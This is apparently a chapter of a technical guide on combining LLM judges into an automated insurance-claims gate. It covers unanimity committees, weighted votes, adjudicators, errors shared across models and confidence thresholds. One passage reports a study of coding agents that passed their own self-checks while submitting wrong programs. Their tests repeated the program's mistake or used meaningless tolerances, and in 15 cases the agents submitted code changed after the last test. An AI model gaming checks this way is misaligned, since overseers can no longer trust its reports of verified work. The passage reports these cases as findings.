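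The six most accurate models then served as both generators and judges. Each generated 82 queries, for a total of 492 candidates. Each judge received the request, the database structure and the query, and voted "correct" or "incorrect". Ullah and Serwadda formed all 63 possible committees of one to six judges and accepted a query only if every member approved it.

The best single judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 120 and 20 billion parameters, had a J of just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones, while stricter judges also rejected many correct queries. The best pairs and trios did slightly better than the best single judges, accepting almost every correct query and less than about 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted a low and fairly uniform share of wrong queries, but they also accepted fewer correct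 ones. The only committee of six continued this trend.

Adding a judge to a committee that accepts only by unanimous vote can only turn acceptances into rejections, so neither share can rise. The experiment also shows how much the results depend on the choice of judges. Committees with both gpt-oss models were often near the top for their size, and those with Google's gemma3 or Meta's codellama were more often near the bottom. Some pairs did worse than a good judge alone.

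Models that wrote queries well did not always judge them well. Google's codegemma solved almost all 82 tasks but was the weakest single judge, with a J near or below zero for almost every generator. The researchers had chosen the models that wrote the best queries as judges partly because teams would be more likely to trust them.

The results also depended on which model wrote the query. The larger gpt-oss model scored a J above 0.8 on codellama's queries and just under 0.8 on codegemma's, far above its overall figure. Codellama scored about zero on its own queries, while the strongest models judged their own queries well. If one model writes most of a company's queries, the company should test its committee on that model's queries rather than on a mix of queries from different models.

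The exact levels aren't a reliable guide to current systems, because the experiment used open models that newer ones have overtaken and its tasks all concern one shop's database. Five of the six generators got almost everything right, so there were few wrong queries, and a handful of votes could change the false-accept rate substantially. The experiment didn't compare unanimity with a majority or a weighted vote.

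### Ties and missing votes

An odd number of judges prevents ties only if there are two options. With three labels, nine judges can split four, four and one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found ties on 0.4 to 1.1% of three-label items and broke them with a fixed pseudo-random rule, so that a rerun gave the same result. That is fine for measuring a panel's average accuracy, but a tie on a real payment claim is a good reason to escalate, because the rule would decide the payment at random.

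Missing votes caused larger errors in Jain and colleagues' study, which used judges' votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. About 9.7% of votes were missing or in the wrong format, and with a simple majority the estimate was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. After the researchers repaired the data, 3.5% of votes were still missing and the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

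The majority rule required eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection. Missing votes hurt a rule requiring ten even more. They hardly affected the four-objection veto, which counted only "invalid" votes and so treated a missing vote as approval. This happened to work well because most of the feedback was valid. It could be dangerous for an insurer, because a judge that crashes on long, complicated files would be unable to object to the very claims that need an objection.

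A sensible approach is to rerun a failed call a few times and escalate if it still fails. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* allowed up to three attempts at each judgment.

### A second judge that can only demote

Requiring unanimity takes fewer evaluations if the second judge checks only the outputs that the first has passed. A single failure is enough to reject an output, so a second verdict wouldn't change the result.

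Veys and colleagues used this design to grade how well a skill matched a sentence in a job advert, from 0 for nonsense to 4 for a perfect match. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered up to four yes-or-no questions in order, and the first "no" fixed the grade. The questions were whether the skill was in the right field, whether the sentence mentioned the activity, whether the skill was neither too broad nor too narrow, and whether it was equivalent to one that a person had chosen. For pairs that passed the first two questions, a Google Gemma model answered the third again and, if the pair passed, the fourth. It could lower a grade of 3 or 4 but never raise one.

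The second judge re-examined 31,557 pairs and demoted 6,449 of them, about 20%, while adding only about 1% to the number of model calls. These figures don't show how many of the demotions were correct. Because this kind of rule only allows demotions, it can remove false accepts and add false rejects, but not the reverse, so it suits a first judge that is too generous.

The first judge graded generously, and the combined grades were still generous after a second judge was added. On a sample of 280 pairs, a human expert who couldn't see the system's grades gave a lower grade than the system on 29% and a higher one on 12%. A separate model reviewer found the labels about as generous with two judges as with one. However, the team had also reworded the third question between the two versions, mainly because the old wording led to too many rejections, and this change could have hidden an improvement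 from the second judge.

The insurer's equivalent would be a second model that rereads only the "pay" verdicts and can send them to a handler. It would not help customers whose claims the first model wrongly denied, because catching those errors would require another judge that rereads the denials.

### Weighting votes by past errors

An equal vote wastes information if one judge is much better than the others. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The good judge votes "pay" and the other two vote "deny". The good judge's vote puts the odds in favour of "pay" at 9 to 1, and each "deny" vote multiplies those odds by 4/6. The final odds are 4 to 1, so "pay" is 80% likely to be right even though the majority voted "deny".

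By the same calculation, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability *a* is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is about 2.2 for the good judge and 0.4 for each of the others. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

With enough labelled claims, the insurer can simply count each judge's errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without any labels. Their example was the patient record, where several observers may report different things and nobody knows the true answer. The method alternates between two steps:

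1. Treat the current best guesses, usually the majority votes to begin with, as the truth, and estimate how often each judge gives each answer for each true answer.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each true answer is for every case.

The method repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Because it keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, it can detect that one judge's "deny" votes are reliable but that the same judge approves too many bad payments.

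The method's weakness is that it assumes the judges' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states explicitly. If most judges make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as accuracy and gives a lower rating to the judge that was right.

In the simulations of *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), learned weights beat an equal vote whenever the judges were independent and differed in quality. Weighting can also help with real models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used 18 judges to rank 45 models and found that weighted votes did at least as well as equal ones, with the largest gains when there were few judges or comparisons. *AGORA* (2026) reports that Dawid and Skene's older method needs several times as many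 items as its own to reach the same accuracy.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. Nine models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In three of the datasets, they judged how sentences relate to each other, and in the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two responses is better. The table gives the percentage of items each rule got right.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
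|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Weighting made almost no difference, and on three datasets the best judge alone beat every combination. The main cause is that the models made the same mistakes, which no set of weights can correct. Picking the best judge and weighting by measured accuracy both require labelled cases. An insurer with a few hundred labelled claims should therefore begin by testing each judge alone.

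Hand-set weights also need checking. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) describes a Google system in which three agents vote on whether a product in an online shop is in the wrong category. The agents' votes have weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, and the system reports an error if the "error" votes total at least 2. The agent with a weight of 2 can reach that total alone, while the other two together reach only 1.5, so that agent's vote always decides the verdict. An additional override makes no difference, because it applies only when the same agent has already voted "error".

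The system scored 0.99 out of 1 on a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided. But the deciding agent relied mainly on the distance between the listed category and the true category supplied by the test. In actual use nobody would know the true category, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system would work.

### Tests and other executable checks

Ordinary code can do some checks, such as confirming that a payout is below the policy limit and that the policy was in force on the day of the loss. An output that fails such a check is wrong no matter how many models voted for it, so the insurer should run these checks first and hold the vote among the outputs that pass.

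A check of this kind catches only the errors it covers. Passing a test shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. A formal proof covers every input, but only for the property specified, which may not be the one intended. False rejects come from mistakes in the check, such as an outdated policy limit.

Models increasingly write the tests too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* measured how well they do this for programs that simulate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected programs with known faults. As with codegemma, the model that was best at writing programs was not the best at checking them. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but its tests succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra's. Only 54.1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs were correct, but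 its tests succeeded 74.3% of the time.

The study also examined 249 wrong programs that coding agents had submitted after checking their own work. A panel of models judged that 73.1% of the agents had tested too few kinds of case. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program. One agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results, so every test passed. Another allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program returning zero would have passed. In 15 cases, the agent changed the program after the last test and submitted the untested version. A gate can easily prevent this by accepting only the exact file that passed.

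Having a different model do the testing helped. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the code, sent back written feedback and decided when to submit. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote programs alone in a single pass. Some of the gain must come from running and revising the code, which the single-pass models couldn't do.

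### A model that reads the competing outputs

Voting rules don't account for the reasons behind a vote. If two runs deny a claim because they overlooked a receipt that the third run found, a majority vote denies the claim. An adjudicator that reads all three outputs can notice the receipt.

In the scientific coding study, three judges labelled what went wrong with each agent's checks, choosing as many of six categories as applied. Their labels differed in 145 of the 249 cases. For those cases, the adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, received the original evidence and the judges' labels and reasons, but not their names. It was told not to count votes or defer to a particular judge, and it could add labels that none of the three had given.

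Such an adjudicator can correct a mistake that every judge made, which no vote can do. It can also overturn three judges who were right. It sees only disputed cases, so it can't catch mistakes on which the judges agree. According to the study, both the judges and the adjudicator may have misclassified cases. To find out whether an adjudicator reduces errors, the insurer would have to compare the adjudicator's decisions on disputed claims with a handler's and with a simple majority's.

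There is some evidence that having a model read the outputs works better than counting votes. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) ran several teams of agents on the same task and gave their logs to a model that wrote the final answer. This solved more tasks than a majority vote in many set-ups and no fewer in the rest. It still solved fewer than always choosing the best team would have, partly because mistakes in a long log are hard to spot.

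The result also depends on what the adjudicator reads. A paper-reviewing tool from the United Nations University divides conflicting reviews into two camps and sends the judge only the highest-scoring review from each. The judge receives one review per side whether the split is two-to-one or two-to-two, so ties need no special handling and the judge cannot favour a camp for being larger. In the tool's own examples, however, reviews that recommend rejection have much lower scores than the others. If the score rates the paper rather than the review, the judge always receives the mildest case for rejection, which favours acceptance.

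### Selecting one output or merging several

An adjudicator can either choose one of the outputs or write a new one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first selection and the second fusion.

Selection can't do better than the best candidate, but it can often do much better than a single attempt. In the scientific coding study, Claude Opus 5 wrote a correct program in 85.9% of attempts when it could run and revise its code, and the chance that at least one of three attempts was correct was 96.5%. A perfect selector would add more than ten percentage points, and a random one would add nothing. Plurality voting, one kind of selector, fails whenever the right answer isn't the most common one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) addresses this by training a model to read the candidates and write its own final solution.

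Merging is more attractive when every candidate is partly right, as when one run has read the repair bill correctly and another the exclusion clause. But *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) notes that the merged answer can differ from every input. It is then a new candidate output, and the votes for the old ones don't apply to it. If one run calculates $400 and another $900, merging them might produce $650, which neither run calculated and the policy may not support.

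Merging can also hide disagreement between models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a system that shuffles the candidates and tells the merging model to answer as though it were addressing the task directly. Without that instruction, phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appear in the answer. The instruction makes the answer read better, but a claims handler couldn't tell from the answer that the models had disagreed. The gate should therefore show the original outputs to whoever reviews the claim.

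Lists are easier to merge because a program can count votes for each item. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) has several models list the security requirements for a piece of software, then counts the votes for each requirement, either weighting all models equally or giving reliable ones more weight. The insurer could do the same with the documents missing from a claim file. If it keeps every item that any run mentions, it will catch more missing documents but also ask customers for papers they have already sent. Keeping only the items that all the runs mention would reduce these unnecessary requests but overlook more missing documents.

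For a payment, selecting one run's output is usually safer, because the amount comes with a single calculation that a handler can check line by line. A letter explaining the decision can draw on several runs, provided the finished letter goes back through the gate before anyone sends it.

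## When models agree and are wrong

In the earlier example, each of three judges passed 30% of wrong outputs, but all three together passed only 2.7%. That calculation assumed their mistakes were independent, and language models' mistakes usually aren't. A shared error is a mistake that several runs or models make on the same case. A gate that accepts an output when the votes agree can't catch a shared error, because the votes look the same as they would if every model were right.

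### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose *N* jurors choose between two verdicts, each juror is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *N* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *N*/2, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from *N*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If *p* is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

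Errors are independent if learning that one juror got a case wrong doesn't change the chance that another did too. Jurors' errors can be dependent even if the jurors never speak to each other. For example, if an exclusion clause is badly worded, most of their errors will be on the claims that depend on it.

### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure the overlap between two judges, mark each case 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if not, then calculate the correlation *ρ* between the two lists. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. With an average correlation of *ρ* between pairs, the effective number of votes is

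*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten neighbours yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. Averaging *N* independent votes divides their variance by *N*. If the votes are correlated, the divisor is the smaller number that the formula gives.

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. Adding more judges at the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/*ρ*, about 2.3.

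Kohli measured that correlation on RewardBench for the panel of nine models from seven companies. On the other three datasets, the same models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one of these, MNLI, five models provided 1.96 of the 2.18 votes, and removing any one of six particular models made the panel more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

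The right answer to an MNLI item is the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the judges' shared "errors" are defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Zhang (2026) recorded a more extreme case in *Unanimously Bullish*. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily "Buy" or "Sell" calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all chose "Buy" more than 95% of the time, so they were nearly always right together or wrong together. Their correlation was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

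### Unanimity when errors are shared

Now suppose the insurer's three judges share some of their errors. On half of the wrong outputs they judge independently, and all three pass 2.7% of them. On the other half they always agree, and pass 30%. Each judge still passes 30% of wrong outputs overall, so testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the shared errors. All three together pass 0.5 × 2.7% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 16%, of wrong outputs.

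| Judges who must all approve | Wrong outputs passed, independent errors | Wrong outputs passed, judges alike half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 15.0% |

At $100 per false accept, 100 wrong outputs would cost the insurer about $1,600 instead of $270. Adding more judges barely helps, because 15% of wrong outputs get through no matter how many judges there are.

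The correlation between any two of these judges is 0.5. Given that correlation and their individual error rates, all three could pass anywhere from 9% to 19.5% of wrong outputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail at once. The insurer therefore has to collect outputs it knows to be wrong and count how many all three judges pass.

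In Kohli's results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items and wrong on 29 of those, an accepted-error rate of 9.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong label. A gate that required unanimity would have escalated those 22 items and accepted the 29.

### Separately written programs that fail together

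Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Swedish State Railways ran two versions of its signalling software around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. This check protects passengers only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

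Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

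Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. They remembered that the angle might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They had tested only one small program, and they warned that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted but did not claim it was useless.

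*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the programs that failed together had used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the tool or the language didn't prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests.

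Voting was still worthwhile. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs would outvote. No group of three failed more than 419 times. At the 95th percentile, though, voting made little difference, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three, because it removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

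### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The average across pairs of models was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

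Having the same developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. More accurate models again made more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance. An insurer that builds its panel from the best available models should therefore expect them to share many of their remaining errors.

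On a benchmark of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave the models 305 questions with four options each. The vote scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

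Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to shared errors. Uneven quality also contributed, since ten of the 15 models scored below 0.80 and could outvote the stronger five. But if the models' errors had been independent, even this panel would have been right about 98% of the time, so the weaker models can't explain most of the shortfall.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. The insurer's models could similarly all fail on a claim file with a missing page.

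Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). No voting rule that selects one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of problems. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, which is still above the prediction.

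The form of the question made a large difference to how often every model failed. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these and had models write their own answers, and every model failed on ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will probably choose the right answer by luck, so the whole pool rarely fails, but this doesn't help the gate choose which model's answer to accept.

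Whether the wrong answers match also matters when a gate can escalate. If every model calculates a different wrong payout, the gate detects the disagreement and sends the claim to a handler. It falsely accepts a payout only if enough models calculate the same wrong one.

A high confidence score also gives little protection against shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. Average confidence on the wrong answers they shared was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so a gate relying on confidence would have accepted many of those answers. The sample was too small to establish that the models shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

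### Repeating one model or asking several

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one model can remove only its random errors. Suppose the right verdict on a claim is "pay", but the insurer's model returns "deny" on 60% of runs. More runs then make the wrong verdict more likely to win the vote, and make it look more certain. The majority is wrong 65% of the time with three runs, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101.

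In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this with 13 open models and up to 30 runs per question. On school maths problems, a single run was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 runs was right on 54% of problems. A plurality vote captured almost none of that potential gain, because it converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. The models had to answer before explaining, which probably left little random variation for a vote to remove. Wang and colleagues, who reported much larger gains from voting, let their model reason first.

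Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. The models also estimated quantities that are hard to look up, and about 87% of their squared error came from a bias shared by all of a model's runs on the same question. Averaging the runs reduced the error by only about 6%. If the insurer's model tends to underestimate repair costs for a certain car, the average of 30 estimates will be too low.

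Using different models can expose some of these errors. Chen compared repeated runs of the best single model with six different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated runs and 0.42 for the different models. By the formula above, three votes are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes when they come from repeated runs and 1.6 when they come from different models. With three answers each, the mixed panel was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the repeated runs. On the maths problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

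These gains depend on choosing models of similar quality. Chen also tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, regardless of how similar their accuracy was. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix.

### When wrong answers scatter

A panel of different models can do much better than repeated runs of one model when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (not the Elsevier article of the same name), Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition maths problems. The model's most common answer was right for 11 problems. Four models from different companies also answered each problem once, and choosing the answer they favoured gave the right result for 17. Those were the only problems for which any of the 12 solutions was right, so no method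 of choosing among the solutions could have done better.

Liu's formula distinguishes models being wrong on the same cases from models giving the same wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on the same 10% of cases, and each gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability *s*, they all give that answer on 10% × *s*⁴ of cases. When *s* is 0.9, that is 6.6% of cases, so a unanimity rule would stop about a third of the errors. When *s* is 0.3, it is less than 0.1%, so the rule would stop nearly all of them.

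In Liu's tests, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the competition maths problems. It agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Most questions in the knowledge test had ten options, so having many options doesn't guarantee that models will choose different wrong answers. On the science questions, the panel was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than repeated runs, which could be due to chance.

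*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) calculates how much agreement guarantees a correct answer when a model answers many rewordings of the same question. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the wrong responses, then any answer with over half of all responses must be right. If none accounts for more than a third of the wrong responses, over a third of all responses is enough. But when the most common answer was wrong, the errors were usually more concentrated than either condition allows. A typical case would have needed a threshold of 67 to 75%, and many would have needed more.

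The insurer can make its models' agreement more informative by comparing more than the verdict. Two models that wrongly deny a claim may cite different clauses or calculate different losses. Requiring them to agree on the clause and the amount would escalate those claims, but it would not catch errors where both models misread a clause in the same way.

### What reduces shared error

Using models from different developers has a small measured benefit. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

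Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain this. If two judges pass wrong outputs at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both pass is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges each pass 30% of wrong outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both pass 16.6% of wrong outputs. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 14.5%, while lowering each judge's own rate to 20% at the original correlation reduces it to 9.8%. Choosing more accurate judges can therefore prevent more shared errors than choosing less correlated ones.

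Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open models judging true and false statements. They read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the insurer would learn far more by testing pairs on its own claims than by comparing the models' makers.

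Judges can also make the same error because they rely on the same evidence. If every judge reads the same faulty summary of a repair bill, they may all approve the wrong payout, even if different companies built them. To reduce this risk, one judge could read the original bill instead, or check the amount against the garage's records. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two specifications were prepared independently and compared before programming began. The comparison exposed faults that the programs would otherwise have inherited. The project didn't test its assumption that the programs failed independently, so it provides no figure for how much shared error this removed. Manrique and colleagues recommend giving models authoritative legal sources, but they tested all 15 models without any, so the size of that benefit is also unknown.

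Executable checks can stop some of the errors that every model has approved. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the 200 tests excluded five programs that crashed and four that gave wrong answers, but passed 21 that later failed. A fault that causes 419 failures in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests. Someone who thought to include a single test with three points almost in a line could have exposed the circle mistake.

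The insurer can also look for contradictions without knowing the right answers. It could ask a model in separate runs whether the policy covers a loss and whether the policy excludes it. If both answers are yes, at least one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements this way. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed 30 to 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted in writing. It missed the rest because at least one of the models had consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

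They also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted statements by how likely they were to be false. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On new datasets, this fell to 64–66%. The method requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide. A ranking this weak shouldn't decide claims, but it could help choose which agreed claims a handler checks in addition to a random sample.

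## Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee

Judges share errors, so the insurer can't work out from their agreement how many accepted claims will be wrong. It can instead have claims experts label a few hundred past claims, count the gate's mistakes at each possible threshold, and calculate how high the true error rate might be. This works even when judges share errors, because the count includes those errors.

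The insurer needs a confidence score and a rule for setting the threshold. The rule provides the guarantee, and the score determines how many claims the gate can accept while still meeting that guarantee.

### Four confidence signals

A gate can get its score in four ways:

- Stated confidence: the model writes how sure it is, for example "90%".
- Token probability: the software reads the probability that the model gave to the word "pay" when it wrote it.
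- Agreement among samples: the share of repeated runs that return the same verdict.
- Simulated annotators: the judge answers several times, each time after reading examples of how one particular person decided similar cases. The score is the average probability of the winning verdict, which falls when the simulated people disagree.

A good score is well calibrated, which researchers usually check by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gap between score and accuracy. It also ranks well, meaning right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A judge that always gives a score of 87% and is right 87% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the gate can't use that score to choose which verdicts to accept.

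A judge's stated confidence can be close to its actual accuracy on average and still not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 70B judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, its stated confidence was off by only 5.9 percentage points on average. Yet right verdicts received higher confidence than wrong ones just 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. The token probability was off by 9.2 points but ranked verdicts correctly 75% of the time. Ranking matters more for a guarantee, because the labelled claims supply the error rate at each threshold. The cost rule also needs calibration, because it treats the score as a probability.

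In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi compared three of the signals on judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. A verdict counted as right if it matched people's preference. The table gives the average gap between score and accuracy, and how often a right verdict scored higher than a wrong one.

| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo: gap | GPT-4 Turbo: ranking | Mistral 7B: gap | Mistral 7B: ranking |
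|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 21.7 points | 64% | 37.4 points | 46% |
| Stated confidence | 21.5 points | 55% | 41.4 points | 49% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 72% | 7.5 points | 63% |

Simulated annotators did best on every measure, but most of the improvement probably came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from real people's choices. When the researchers put random labels on GPT-4's examples, the gap was still only 11.3 points.

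Both judges are old models, and some newer ones state their confidence much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

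Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. A gate mainly uses the top of the confidence scale, where models also differ. On a mathematical proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's highest confidence level was off by less than one point and Gemini 3.1's by 12.

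A model's stated confidence can be very unreliable, even if the model is recent. Lail asked GPT-5.6 to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had a weak hint, although its predictions were about equally far off in both cases.

Token probabilities depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The share of correct rankings rose from 57% to 76%. The insurer therefore has to set its threshold with the exact prompt it will use. A threshold set on a model's own answers also doesn't carry over to another model's answers, which tend to get lower token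 probabilities. Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities.

Agreement among samples can also mislead, because repeated runs often make the same mistake. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence by averaging the confidence figures from the runs that gave the winning answer. This score was off by 18 points on familiar question types and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these errors to 10 and 18 points.

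### From a score to a guarantee

Jung and colleagues turn any of these scores into a guarantee as follows:

1. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the cases the gate will handle. The judge gives a verdict and a score on each.
2. The designer lists the possible thresholds from strictest to loosest.
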